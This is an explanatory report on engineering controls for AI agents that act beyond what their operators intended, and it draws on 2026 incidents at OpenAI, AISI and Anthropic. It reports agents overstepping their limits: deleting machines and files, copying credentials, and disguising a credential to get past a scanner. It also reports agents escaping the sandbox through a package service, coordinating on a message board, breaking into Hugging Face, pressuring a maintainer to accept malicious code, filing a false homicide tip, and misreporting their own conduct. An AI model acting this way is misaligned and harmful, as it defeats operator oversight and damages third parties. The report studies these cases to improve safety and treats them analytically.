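# Engineering controls for AI agents that act against their operators' intent

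## What engineering controls and operator intent mean

Engineering controls for AI agents are technical measures that prevent or limit harm when an agent does something its operator did not want. They work whether or not the agent, or any person, follows a rule. The term comes from workplace safety, where it covers a guard over a saw blade but not a poster telling workers to keep their fingers clear. These controls matter for AI because companies now let language models run code, log in to systems and delete files, and the models sometimes do these things where nobody wanted them to.

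### Agents, operators and harnesses

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it turns some of that text into actions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains how this works. The developer gives the model a list of tools, which are programs such as a web browser or a command line, with a note on what each one does and how to address it. To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it, known as a tool call. The tool runs, its response is added to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn. Some tool calls only read information, but others have effects that are hard or impossible to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

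An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that change things outside itself. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and is entitled to set its task and limits. The harness is the ordinary software between the model and the outside world. It passes the model its instructions, executes its tool calls and records them. To delete a file, for example, the model only writes a request, which the harness carries out or refuses. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the harness checks each requested call in several steps before anything runs, so a control can act before the call takes effect.

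### What the operator said, meant and authorised

An instruction is the words the operator gave. The intent is the result the operator wants, achieved without doing anything they would object to. The authorised scope is the actions, systems and data that the operator has permitted for a task, explicitly or by clear implication. Between colleagues these usually match, so people rarely distinguish them.

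In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop", and the assistant deletes all the files. Deletion roughly fits the wording of the request, but the user's intent was presumably to have things tidied.

Exceeded authorisation is harder to see, because an agent can exceed its authorisation without doing any damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a worker, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. The deleted emails turn out to be promotions, and the inbox may now look exactly as Emily wanted. Still, she asked only for suggestions and kept the decision for herself. The agent would pass a test that scores only damage, but Zhang and colleagues argue that Emily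 has lost some control over what happens in her name, whatever the outcome. There is also nothing to stop the agent from deleting an important email in the same way.

*MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on safety checks for agents that operate phones, offers a usable rule for what counts as "clear implication": information the agent meets during a task may fill in a missing detail, but it cannot authorise an additional operation. If a user asks the agent to add the address of her hotel to tomorrow's calendar entry, the agent may take the address from the booking confirmation. If the same confirmation contains an instruction to forward her itinerary to an outside address, the agent may not comply, because she never asked it to disclose anything. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent does not have permission to delete the files in a workspace just because it is able to.

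They also made the distinction measurable. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented real cases and, for each task, separately recorded the instruction, what would count as completing it, and specific actions that were not authorised. They then ran four models in three harnesses (OpenHands, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK) and deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible. Agents took at least one such action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completion was almost no indication that an agent had stayed within its authorisation. Because the researchers built some kind of pressure into the tasks, drawing on documented failures and earlier research, the overall rate is better read as describing awkward situations where only the agent's own conduct keeps it in bounds, rather than ordinary office work.

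### A mistake, an overreach and a knowing violation

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that the model tried to define a temporary directory by changing HOME, the setting that tells programs where a user's personal folder is, and deleted the personal folder instead. Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake". Applied to a program, the phrase can mean that the model's plan stayed within the authorised scope but its execution did not. Most of the deletions happened in a full-access mode without a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. The Decoder reported that OpenAI considers the deletions extremely rare and accepts that they should not happen even in that mode.

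A mistake can also be about the world outside the agent. The security-testing firm Irregular told OpenAI models to exploit weaknesses in a simulated environment, and told them they had no internet access. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet, and that the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. A model broke into the real website. Taken literally, its instructions covered that target, but Irregular meant the simulated one and had no right to authorise an attack on anyone else's website.

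OpenAI published summaries, produced by its automated monitor, of what GPT-5.6 Sol had done inside the company, and one shows overreach. A user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. When the model could not find those names where it looked, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone. The user had specified which machines to delete, so the model was changing the instruction rather than filling in a missing detail.

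A second summary shows the difference between intent and authorisation more clearly. A user asked the model to keep a data-processing job running. When the job could not read its files, the model searched hidden stores of login credentials, copied some to another machine and restarted the job. The user wanted the job to run but had not authorised the model to find and move credentials. OpenAI attributes such behaviour largely to the model's eagerness to finish and to a permissive reading of instructions that treats anything not explicitly prohibited as allowed. Under the definition of authorised scope, by contrast, an action that the instructions do not mention is allowed only if the task clearly implies it.

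Sometimes the operator is at fault for leaving instructions incomplete. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran tests in which agents had to attack a simulated network. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. AISI also gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, but did not say what else they could or could not do with it. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with real outside providers while trying to complete the exercise. According to OpenAI, AISI judged this unsanctioned and also said its own missing instruction may have contributed. Both judgements seem right, because a boundary can be too vague to prevent an act but still clear enough to judge it unsanctioned afterwards.

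OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the knowing violation. An internal model, trained to work alone for very long periods, noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to recover them. A security scanner blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential that had set off the scanner. It stated, both in comments to the user and in its reasoning (the working text a model produces before it acts), that it was doing so to get around the scanner. "Knowing" here means that text from the time of the act identifies the limit and the purpose of evading it, which requires no theory of machine minds.

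What a model writes afterwards is much weaker evidence. In 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company, and then wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given". That reads like a confession to a knowing violation, but in the same statement, as Information Age quotes it, the agent says it guessed instead of verifying and didn't understand what it was doing, which sounds more like a mistake on top of an overreach. Models can also understate what they did. AISI counts as cheating any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve a task's goal, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it in 12.6% of cybersecurity test runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that models AISI questioned afterwards often failed to admit what they had done, and called it wrong less than half the time.

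### A vessel, a valve and a procedure

Sorting departures this way helps engineers find their causes. They can limit the damage before that work is done, and chemical engineering already has terms for the measures involved.

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. One example is a closed steel vessel full of liquid propane with a heat source connected to it. If someone turns on the heat, the liquid expands, the pressure climbs and the vessel may burst. A relief valve guards against this by opening on its own when the pressure passes a set limit. A written procedure also guards against it, by listing what workers should check before they turn on the heat. Each is a layer of protection, meaning one of several controls that could each stop the same chain of events. The relief valve is an engineering control because it works without anyone following a rule.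 The procedure is an administrative control, a category that also includes instructions and training, and it works only if people follow it. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US workplace safety research agency, ranks engineering controls above administrative ones because they act "without significant human interaction".

This distinction is less clear in real plants. On 13 June 2013 a vessel of this kind burst at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana. The US Chemical Safety Board's case study, *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), describes it as one of a pair of heat exchangers that used hot water to boil propane. Both originally ran all the time, protected by a relief valve on the column they served. In 2001 the company added valves so that it could clean one exchanger while the other ran. Closing those valves cut the idle exchanger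 off from the relief valve. The board found that Williams relied on administrative controls to keep the new valves in the right position and had no written procedure for the work under way that morning. A supervisor investigating a drop in water flow probably opened the hot water to the idle exchanger. The exchanger exploded about three minutes later. Two men died and 167 people reported injuries.

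The plant had a relief valve throughout, but after 2001 it protected the idle exchanger only if people had set other valves correctly. An engineering control had come to depend on an administrative one. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) concludes that a relief valve mounted directly on the equipment is more robust protection than operating procedures or seals that hold other valves in position. Any technical control on an agent can be examined the same way, by asking who must still follow instructions for it to work.

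### Why a sentence is a procedure and a credential can be a valve

Suppose an operator writes "do not delete production machines" in an agent's instructions. The sentence becomes part of the model's input and influences what the model writes next, usually in the desired direction. It doesn't change what the harness will execute or what a cloud provider will accept. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that the harness enforces permission rules, whereas instructions in a prompt only shape what the model tries to do. The instruction is therefore an administrative control, like a workplace procedure that a worker may or may not follow. PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules of this kind.

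A credential is a key or token that a program presents to a service, which looks up what the credential's holder may do. If the credential carries no right to delete, the service refuses every deletion the agent requests with it, whether the agent made a mistake, exceeded its instructions or stated in its reasoning that it was breaking a rule. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe such limits as holding "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

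Some technical measures protect less than they seem to. A harness rule that blocks commands by their wording covers the form the model usually produces, but Anthropic warns that it "isn't a security boundary around the program". A credential without deletion rights protects only as long as the agent cannot obtain another one that has them, and in the data-processing case above, the model searched for other credentials and found some. The comparison with the vessel starts to fail here, because propane under pressure does not search for another way out.

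The analogy with physical controls also fails because a relief valve responds to pressure, the quantity that bursts the vessel, whereas no instrument measures intent. A cloud service can check that a request to delete machine 6 came from a particular credential, but not whether somebody still needs the machine. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that operators should therefore translate what they delegate into terms a machine can enforce, such as named resources, permitted operations, and limits on value and time. For example, "Handle my travel" includes no spending limit until someone specifies one. Engineering controls can enforce these terms, but the terms at best approximate the authorised scope. Anything the operator could not express in them still depends on instructions and judgement.

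### The cleanup agent

This report uses an invented company as its running example. The company's engineers create virtual machines for tests and forget about them, so the cloud bill grows. The company deploys an agent to find and delete unused machines, and the agent makes 10,000 deletion calls a year, or about 27 a day. The agent works in an account that also holds the company's backups and the production machines its customers depend on.

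An operator instructs an agent to delete virtual machines that nobody is using. The operator's intent is to lower the bill without losing work. A machine that runs the accounts once a quarter looks unused on most days, so the instruction can cover it even though the operator would not want it deleted. The authorised scope excludes production machines and backups, a limit that is clearly implied if nobody wrote it down.

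The hazard is that the agent holds a credential that lets it delete anything in the account. This hazard exists even when nothing goes wrong, just as the exchanger at Geismar was dangerous before anyone opened the hot water valve. The number of calls also matters. If the agent made 10,000 deletion calls a year and named the right machine in 99.9% of them, the company would still lose ten machines a year that it meant to keep.

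The same credential can also reach the backups that the company would need to restore a machine after a wrong deletion. PocketOS kept its backups on the same storage volume as its data, so the agent's single deletion removed both, and the most recent surviving backup was months old, as Techzine reported. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes how a website owner named Grigorev responded to a similar loss. He left the agent as it was, but he put more backups in more places, began testing daily that he could restore them, and turned on deletion protection, a setting that makes the cloud service refuse requests to delete.

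## Reconstructing incidents and near misses

Grigorev could repair the right things because he knew how his data had disappeared. When hundreds of agents run at once on shared systems, nobody knows at first how an incident happened, so someone has to reconstruct it.

An investigator starts with a single timeline of what the agents and machines did and what people noticed and decided. The investigator then lists the layers of protection that were meant to prevent the loss, working from the system's design rather than its logs, because a control that nobody installed leaves no record of failing. After marking each layer as held, failed or missing, the investigator goes back through the timeline for early warnings and asks who received each one, what they knew that day and what they decided. The same procedure works for a near miss, an event that could have caused a loss but did not, except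 that the investigator also determines whether a layer of protection or luck prevented the loss.

### From a missing file to a break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reconstructed the events in a technical report and summarised them in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They ran in sandboxes without internet access but could reach Artifactory, which stores software packages and fetches new ones from the internet on request.

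The trouble began in training, two months earlier. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not get and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day other agents had found such notes and were writing their own, using Artifactory as a message board. They could do this without hacking because OpenAI had issued them a shared Artifactory credential. On 26 May agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. At about that time a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, as well as internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

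On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run made themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged something probing the internal network. Responders traced the probing to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. Responders found an administrator account that the agents had created, took the service offline and rebuilt it. They removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators. The rebuild also happened to erase the agents' message board. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC an agent was on the internet again, and by the end of 8 July the agents had a new message board.

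On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had publicly exposed, and posted them on a board used by agents. From 11 to 13 July agents used credentials like these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 production servers and download four private code repositories. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

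Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory identities, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, nearly eight weeks after a team at OpenAI first saw agents on the internet, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation.

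OpenAI's table of key technical events has no entry for 27 June. The alert and the advice to carry on appear only in the body of the technical report, and the sixteen-event timeline in the public summary also omits them. A reader who saw only the timelines would learn what the agents did that week but not when a person could have intervened.

### Nine layers, fewer than they look

| Layer | What happened | Mark |
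|---|---|---|
| Network boundary around the sandbox | It refused direct connections to the internet, but agents went through Artifactory instead | Held, then bypassed |
| Separation between agents | Every agent could read what the others left in Artifactory | Missing |
| Access rights inside Artifactory | Agents became administrators on 26 June and again on 13 July | Failed twice |
| Wall between the sandbox and its host | Agents took control of the virtual machine around the sandbox on 9 July | Failed |
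| Safeguards fitted to released models | OpenAI ran the test without them, to measure what the models could do | Missing by choice |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | OpenAI used it on other work but not on these evaluations | Missing |
| Security alarms on the infrastructure | They raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but not during the attack on Hugging Face | Held in part |
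| People with the power to stop the run | Staff let it continue on 27 June, restarted testing on 7 July and began stopping it on 19 July | Failed twice, then held |
| Hugging Face's own defences | Agents got deep into its systems before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July | Failed, then held |

The top three of the nine layers all depended on Artifactory, so an agent that found a way through it could reach the internet, talk to other agents and collect new privileges. When several layers fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Something similar happened at Geismar, where valves that Williams added for easier cleaning cut an exchanger off from its relief valve. OpenAI had added its package service to make installation easier, and the service opened a way around the company's network boundary. In both cases, the original protection still worked on the path its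 designers had in mind.

The alarms were not fully separate from the systems they monitored either. On 19 July agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, these included credentials belonging to the security monitoring tool. The tool still raised the alert that day, and the exposed credentials don't show that the agents switched it off. But an investigator should not treat the alarm as independent of the systems around it.

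Instructions are also a layer, but outsiders can't fully assess the ones used in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did not publish the specific prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

### Who knew what, and when

By the time the attack on Hugging Face began, three groups at OpenAI had seen part of the problem. The team in late May saw both the board and the internet access. The on-call staff of 27 June knew about the board and knew that agents were using Artifactory to move through the network. The leaders handling the July outage knew that agents had taken over Artifactory, but OpenAI says that the board and its significance were "not apparent" to them. This is odd, because OpenAI's own responders had identified the board eight days before.

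ExploitGym is designed to make models attack software, so an alarm about network probing during a hacking test can look like a sign that the test is working. It may therefore be wrong to blame the events of 27 June on one person's mistake. OpenAI has not published the reasons for the advice, but it has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. This suggests that the person on call had little guidance. Identifying the missing rule would help an investigator prevent the next incident more than identifying that person would.

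Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough, because the message board came out of earlier training runs and the model that led the attack had trained while the board and the internet access existed. The restart on 7 July looks like the worse decision. By then OpenAI had proof of a takeover, and the evaluations had already stopped, so waiting would only have caused delay. Responders had closed the known route to administrator rights by fixing a flaw in a program, and the agents' attempts to regain those rights on 9 July failed. But the responders had not asked why agents were attacking the program, and the same kind of agent went back to work on it.

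US process safety regulations require chemical plants to carry out a safety review before starting up equipment they have significantly modified. The reviewers confirm, among other things, that operating and emergency procedures are in place and adequate. The same rule would work well for restarting AI agents after an incident, but the review has to cover the model as well as the repaired software, because a model keeps what it learned in training even after engineers wipe every machine it used.

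OpenAI published both of its accounts on 26 August. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and in the summary that they "should have", which fits the timeline better.

### An open door in London

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident within days of OpenAI's disclosure, in the same tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside providers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The sample is small, and most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

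The agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer recognized that the code was malicious and refused.

An investigator's table for this case looks quite different from OpenAI's. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems. The agents didn't need to break out to reach the internet, because AISI had deliberately given them open access. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI had judged this an acceptable risk with older models, and it concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI knew how to build the missing layer, since it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

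The evaluation itself had no monitor. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team started reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. OpenAI's responders had received a comparable warning from a comparable tool on 27 June. The two alarms worked about equally well, but the teams responded differently. AISI's staff had an advantage, though, because OpenAI had publicly explained a week earlier what such an alarm could mean.

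The maintainer, who reviews code for a volunteer project, was the last barrier in a government testing programme without knowing that the programme existed. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

### Anthropic counts again

OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to review its own records. On 23 July it began reading transcripts of cybersecurity tests and stopped all such tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs searched, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration at Irregular, a testing firm. Irregular's environment also let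 an OpenAI model attack a real website.

The tests had few layers of defence. Nobody had checked the network paths beforehand, and nobody was reading the logs as the tests ran. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. The earliest incident was in April, and the office of US Congressman Greg Casar stressed in a letter that it had gone undetected for roughly three months.

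In September Anthropic corrected its earlier findings because the AI agent used in its first search had missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which a model broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task, and which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then ran a second search, covering 481 million transcripts. A coarse filter selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

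Anthropic revised its interpretation as well as the count. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it conceded that it had been too sure of this, because its only evidence was the models' own statements. Its researchers had re-run the models from chosen points in the incidents with edited evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

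The re-runs also changed the assessment of one layer of defense, the model's own restraint. An unreleased research model had stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, which Anthropic cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism. In most of the re-runs, however, the model kept attacking. A single success is little evidence of how often a layer will hold. Investigators can learn more by re-running the agent from the same point, which they can't do with a pilot after a crash.

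A third disclosure followed on 9 October. Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved homicide and falsely wrote, "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms. The police received the tip on 18 July and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) lists two further disclosures from the same day. In one, an agent submitted a federal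 form after Anthropic had explicitly told it not to, and in the other, an agent exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying.

Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached a detective. That filter belonged to the police, the safeguard that worked in London belonged to a volunteer, and PyPI removed the malicious package. In all these cases, the company or institute running the agent had no control left between the agent's action and the outside world. Other parties' defences happened to work, though they had been built for other purposes. An operator can't count such defences as a layer of its own, because it has no say in whether they stay in place.

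### Six weeks before Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for passing the warning to TWA.

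The US aviation regulator, the FAA, opened a reporting scheme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, a neutral party with no power over licences, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove identifying details before they share what they learn. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The scheme works because a near miss usually has a witness who knows more than the logs show and has a reason to keep quiet.

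Chemical plants rely more on legal obligation. The US process safety rule requires employers to investigate any incident that caused, or "could reasonably have resulted in", a catastrophic release of a dangerous chemical. They must start within 48 hours, record the contributing factors and act on the findings. A similar rule would have required OpenAI to start investigating the 27 June alert by 29 June, twelve days before agents got into Hugging Face's servers, though the investigators might not have understood the message board in time.

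A near miss gives the company with the cleanup agent information about a failure without the loss of a machine. Suppose the company turns on deletion protection for its production machines. Its agent makes about ten wrong deletion requests a year, and perhaps eight of them now fail because the machine is protected. The company loses two machines and has eight refused requests, each with a complete log of what the agent had read before it chose the wrong target. If the company investigates only the two losses, it leaves out four-fifths of its evidence.

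The aviation model needs adjusting because agents do not volunteer reports and their accounts of what they did are unreliable. Reports have to come from harness logs and staff instead. Companies also need an agreed way to sort the material before anyone reads it, because there is far more of it than in aviation. A pilot might file a handful of reports in a career, while Anthropic's coarse filter alone produced 9.2 million transcripts to review.

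AI companies have hardly any channel for sharing incident reports with each other. METR has proposed that they log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones more deeply, as The Decoder reported. METR's own list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Companies that took part in METR's assessment in early 2026 contributed two more anonymously. Those two resemble the reports NASA collects, because METR might not have heard of them without promising anonymity. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is part of a public monitor that sorts events into incidents and hazards. The monitor can only cover events that are already public, and the misconfiguration at Irregular affected two rival developers before either of them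 published anything about it.

### Investigators on a company's terms

After an air crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate. The airline and the manufacturer supply experts and documents because they know the aircraft best, but the board's staff write the analysis and the board determines the probable cause. The board can issue subpoenas but can't fine anyone, and its reports can't be used in lawsuits for damages, so investigators can work out what happened without also deciding who is liable. Congress set up the Chemical Safety Board, which investigated Geismar, on much the same pattern.

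OpenAI made most of those choices itself. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at its offices for six days in total. The visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI twice invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves from OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the model that led the attack. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them computing credits worth roughly $400,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. They used this model to analyse the incident, in which it had taken part.

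OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that, except where noted in its report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. This assurance is useful, but it applies only to the questions that were asked. The effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's own response were out of scope. None of the seven questions covered the decision to continue on 27 June or the restart on 7 July, although both fell within the agreed dates.

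Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objects that AI companies ignore safety protocols that other industries established long ago. She argues that nuclear and aircraft companies also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders get access to their systems. The comparison is fair, and it also shows that METR, unlike crash investigators, needs a company's goodwill to return for another investigation. METR acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

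These terms were better than no outside investigation, and Anthropic has since offered broader ones. Its agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Both the agreement with METR and these commitments remain voluntary.

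### What companies have to report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice sets specific deadlines, which Fortune (2026) gives as 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe. In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported another case, in which agents had hijacked a German wiki. The Commission would not say when it had received the report, so the public could not tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline.

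AI law has so far adopted accident reporting from older industries, but mostly not near-miss reporting. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. California's 2025 frontier AI law also gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but three of the four kinds of event it lists involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. An invented murder tip in a spam folder or malicious code that a maintainer refused would hardly qualify under either law. The chemical rule would cover equivalent events in a plant because it includes the words "could reasonably have resulted in".

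Prosecutors and legislators are filling some of the gap, but their methods make it riskier for companies to be candid. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week OpenAI published its report. OpenAI had hired outside lawyers and retained the security company CrowdStrike to assist them. Companies often choose this arrangement because it can keep findings confidential in court. Crash investigations avoid much of this problem because the board's conclusions are kept out of damages suits, but AI companies have no such protection when they publish their own conclusions.

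If companies have no duty to report near misses, the timing of a warning depends on what they find and when they choose to disclose it. Cross reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system and reached restricted data on health spending. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. If OpenAI had found and reported the breach within 15 days, the warning would have come before or during the first half of July, when the company was deciding whether to restart its tests.

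## Why agents depart from what operators intend

When OpenAI restarted its ExploitGym tests in July 2026, it had not worked out why agents attacked Artifactory, and the right repair depends on the cause. If an agent has lost an instruction, engineers need to restore it, but if training has rewarded the agent for finding ways out, it will probably keep looking for them after engineers close the first one.

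The evidence from 2026 points to six causes: ambiguous or forgotten instructions, overreach to finish a task, reward hacking that training reinforced, persistence on impossible tasks, goals adopted from other agents, and the agent's own objections to its orders. Honest mistakes, such as the deleted home folders, are separate from these. An agent's written reasoning often suggests which cause applies, but it can be incomplete or misleading. Investigators learn more by changing one suspected cause and running the agent again, though they often find more than one cause.

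### Ambiguous and forgotten instructions

Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents exceed their authorisation and sorted the pressures in their tasks into 14 kinds. Five come from the operator's own words or settings. An instruction may leave its extent open, as "Delete unused machines" does without specifying how long a machine must sit idle to count as unused. An instruction may also allow two readings, or an old one may still seem to be in force. Two goals may conflict without a ranking, or a standing setting may contradict the current request.

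Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested whether coding agents stay in scope more often when the prompt states their limits. They gave agents harmless requests in two versions, which differed only in whether the prompt declared what the user had authorised. Claude Code went out of scope in 17.1% of the paired scenarios without the declaration and 0.0% with it. Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem for testing, because an agent that can read its limits in the prompt does not have to infer them. A test that spells out the limits will therefore make agents look safer than they are with an ordinary, terse request. The result is more encouraging for operators, because writing the scope down takes almost no effort and eliminated the overreach in these scenarios. Investigators can also use the declaration to diagnose a failure. If adding the missing sentence keeps the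 agent in bounds, the instruction was the problem.

A written rule only helps while the model can still read it. A model can take in a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks many harnesses replace earlier text with a summary, which can omit the rule. This appears to have happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, in February 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she told an agent running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, to suggest which emails to delete but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked as intended for weeks on a small test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, it started deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

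When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. Her question had just put the rule in the model's context, so the reply can't show whether the rule was already there when the agent began deleting, or whether the agent knowingly broke it. The harness's record can show whether the rule was there if it preserves the exact text the model received before the first deletion.

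### Overreach to finish the task

An agent can also exceed a clear instruction because the extra step helps finish the job, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the three wrong virtual machines and the copied credentials. In the virtual machine case, the model stopped once the user objected. Stopping is a useful sign of overreach rather than disagreement, because an agent that disagrees with its orders may carry on by another route.

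OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) measures how this tendency grew from one model to the next. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue real internal coding sessions from the same points. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so the agents could not damage real systems. A monitor then graded the final turn for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol took grade 3 destructive actions in about 0.019% of cases, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5.

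That is roughly a sixfold increase from a very low base. In 100,000 cases, the new model would take about 19 destructive actions and the old one about three. Because these counts are small, it is more certain that the rate rose than that it rose sixfold. OpenAI saw a similar rise in grade 3 actions overall when it monitored real internal use. The simulation was also fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

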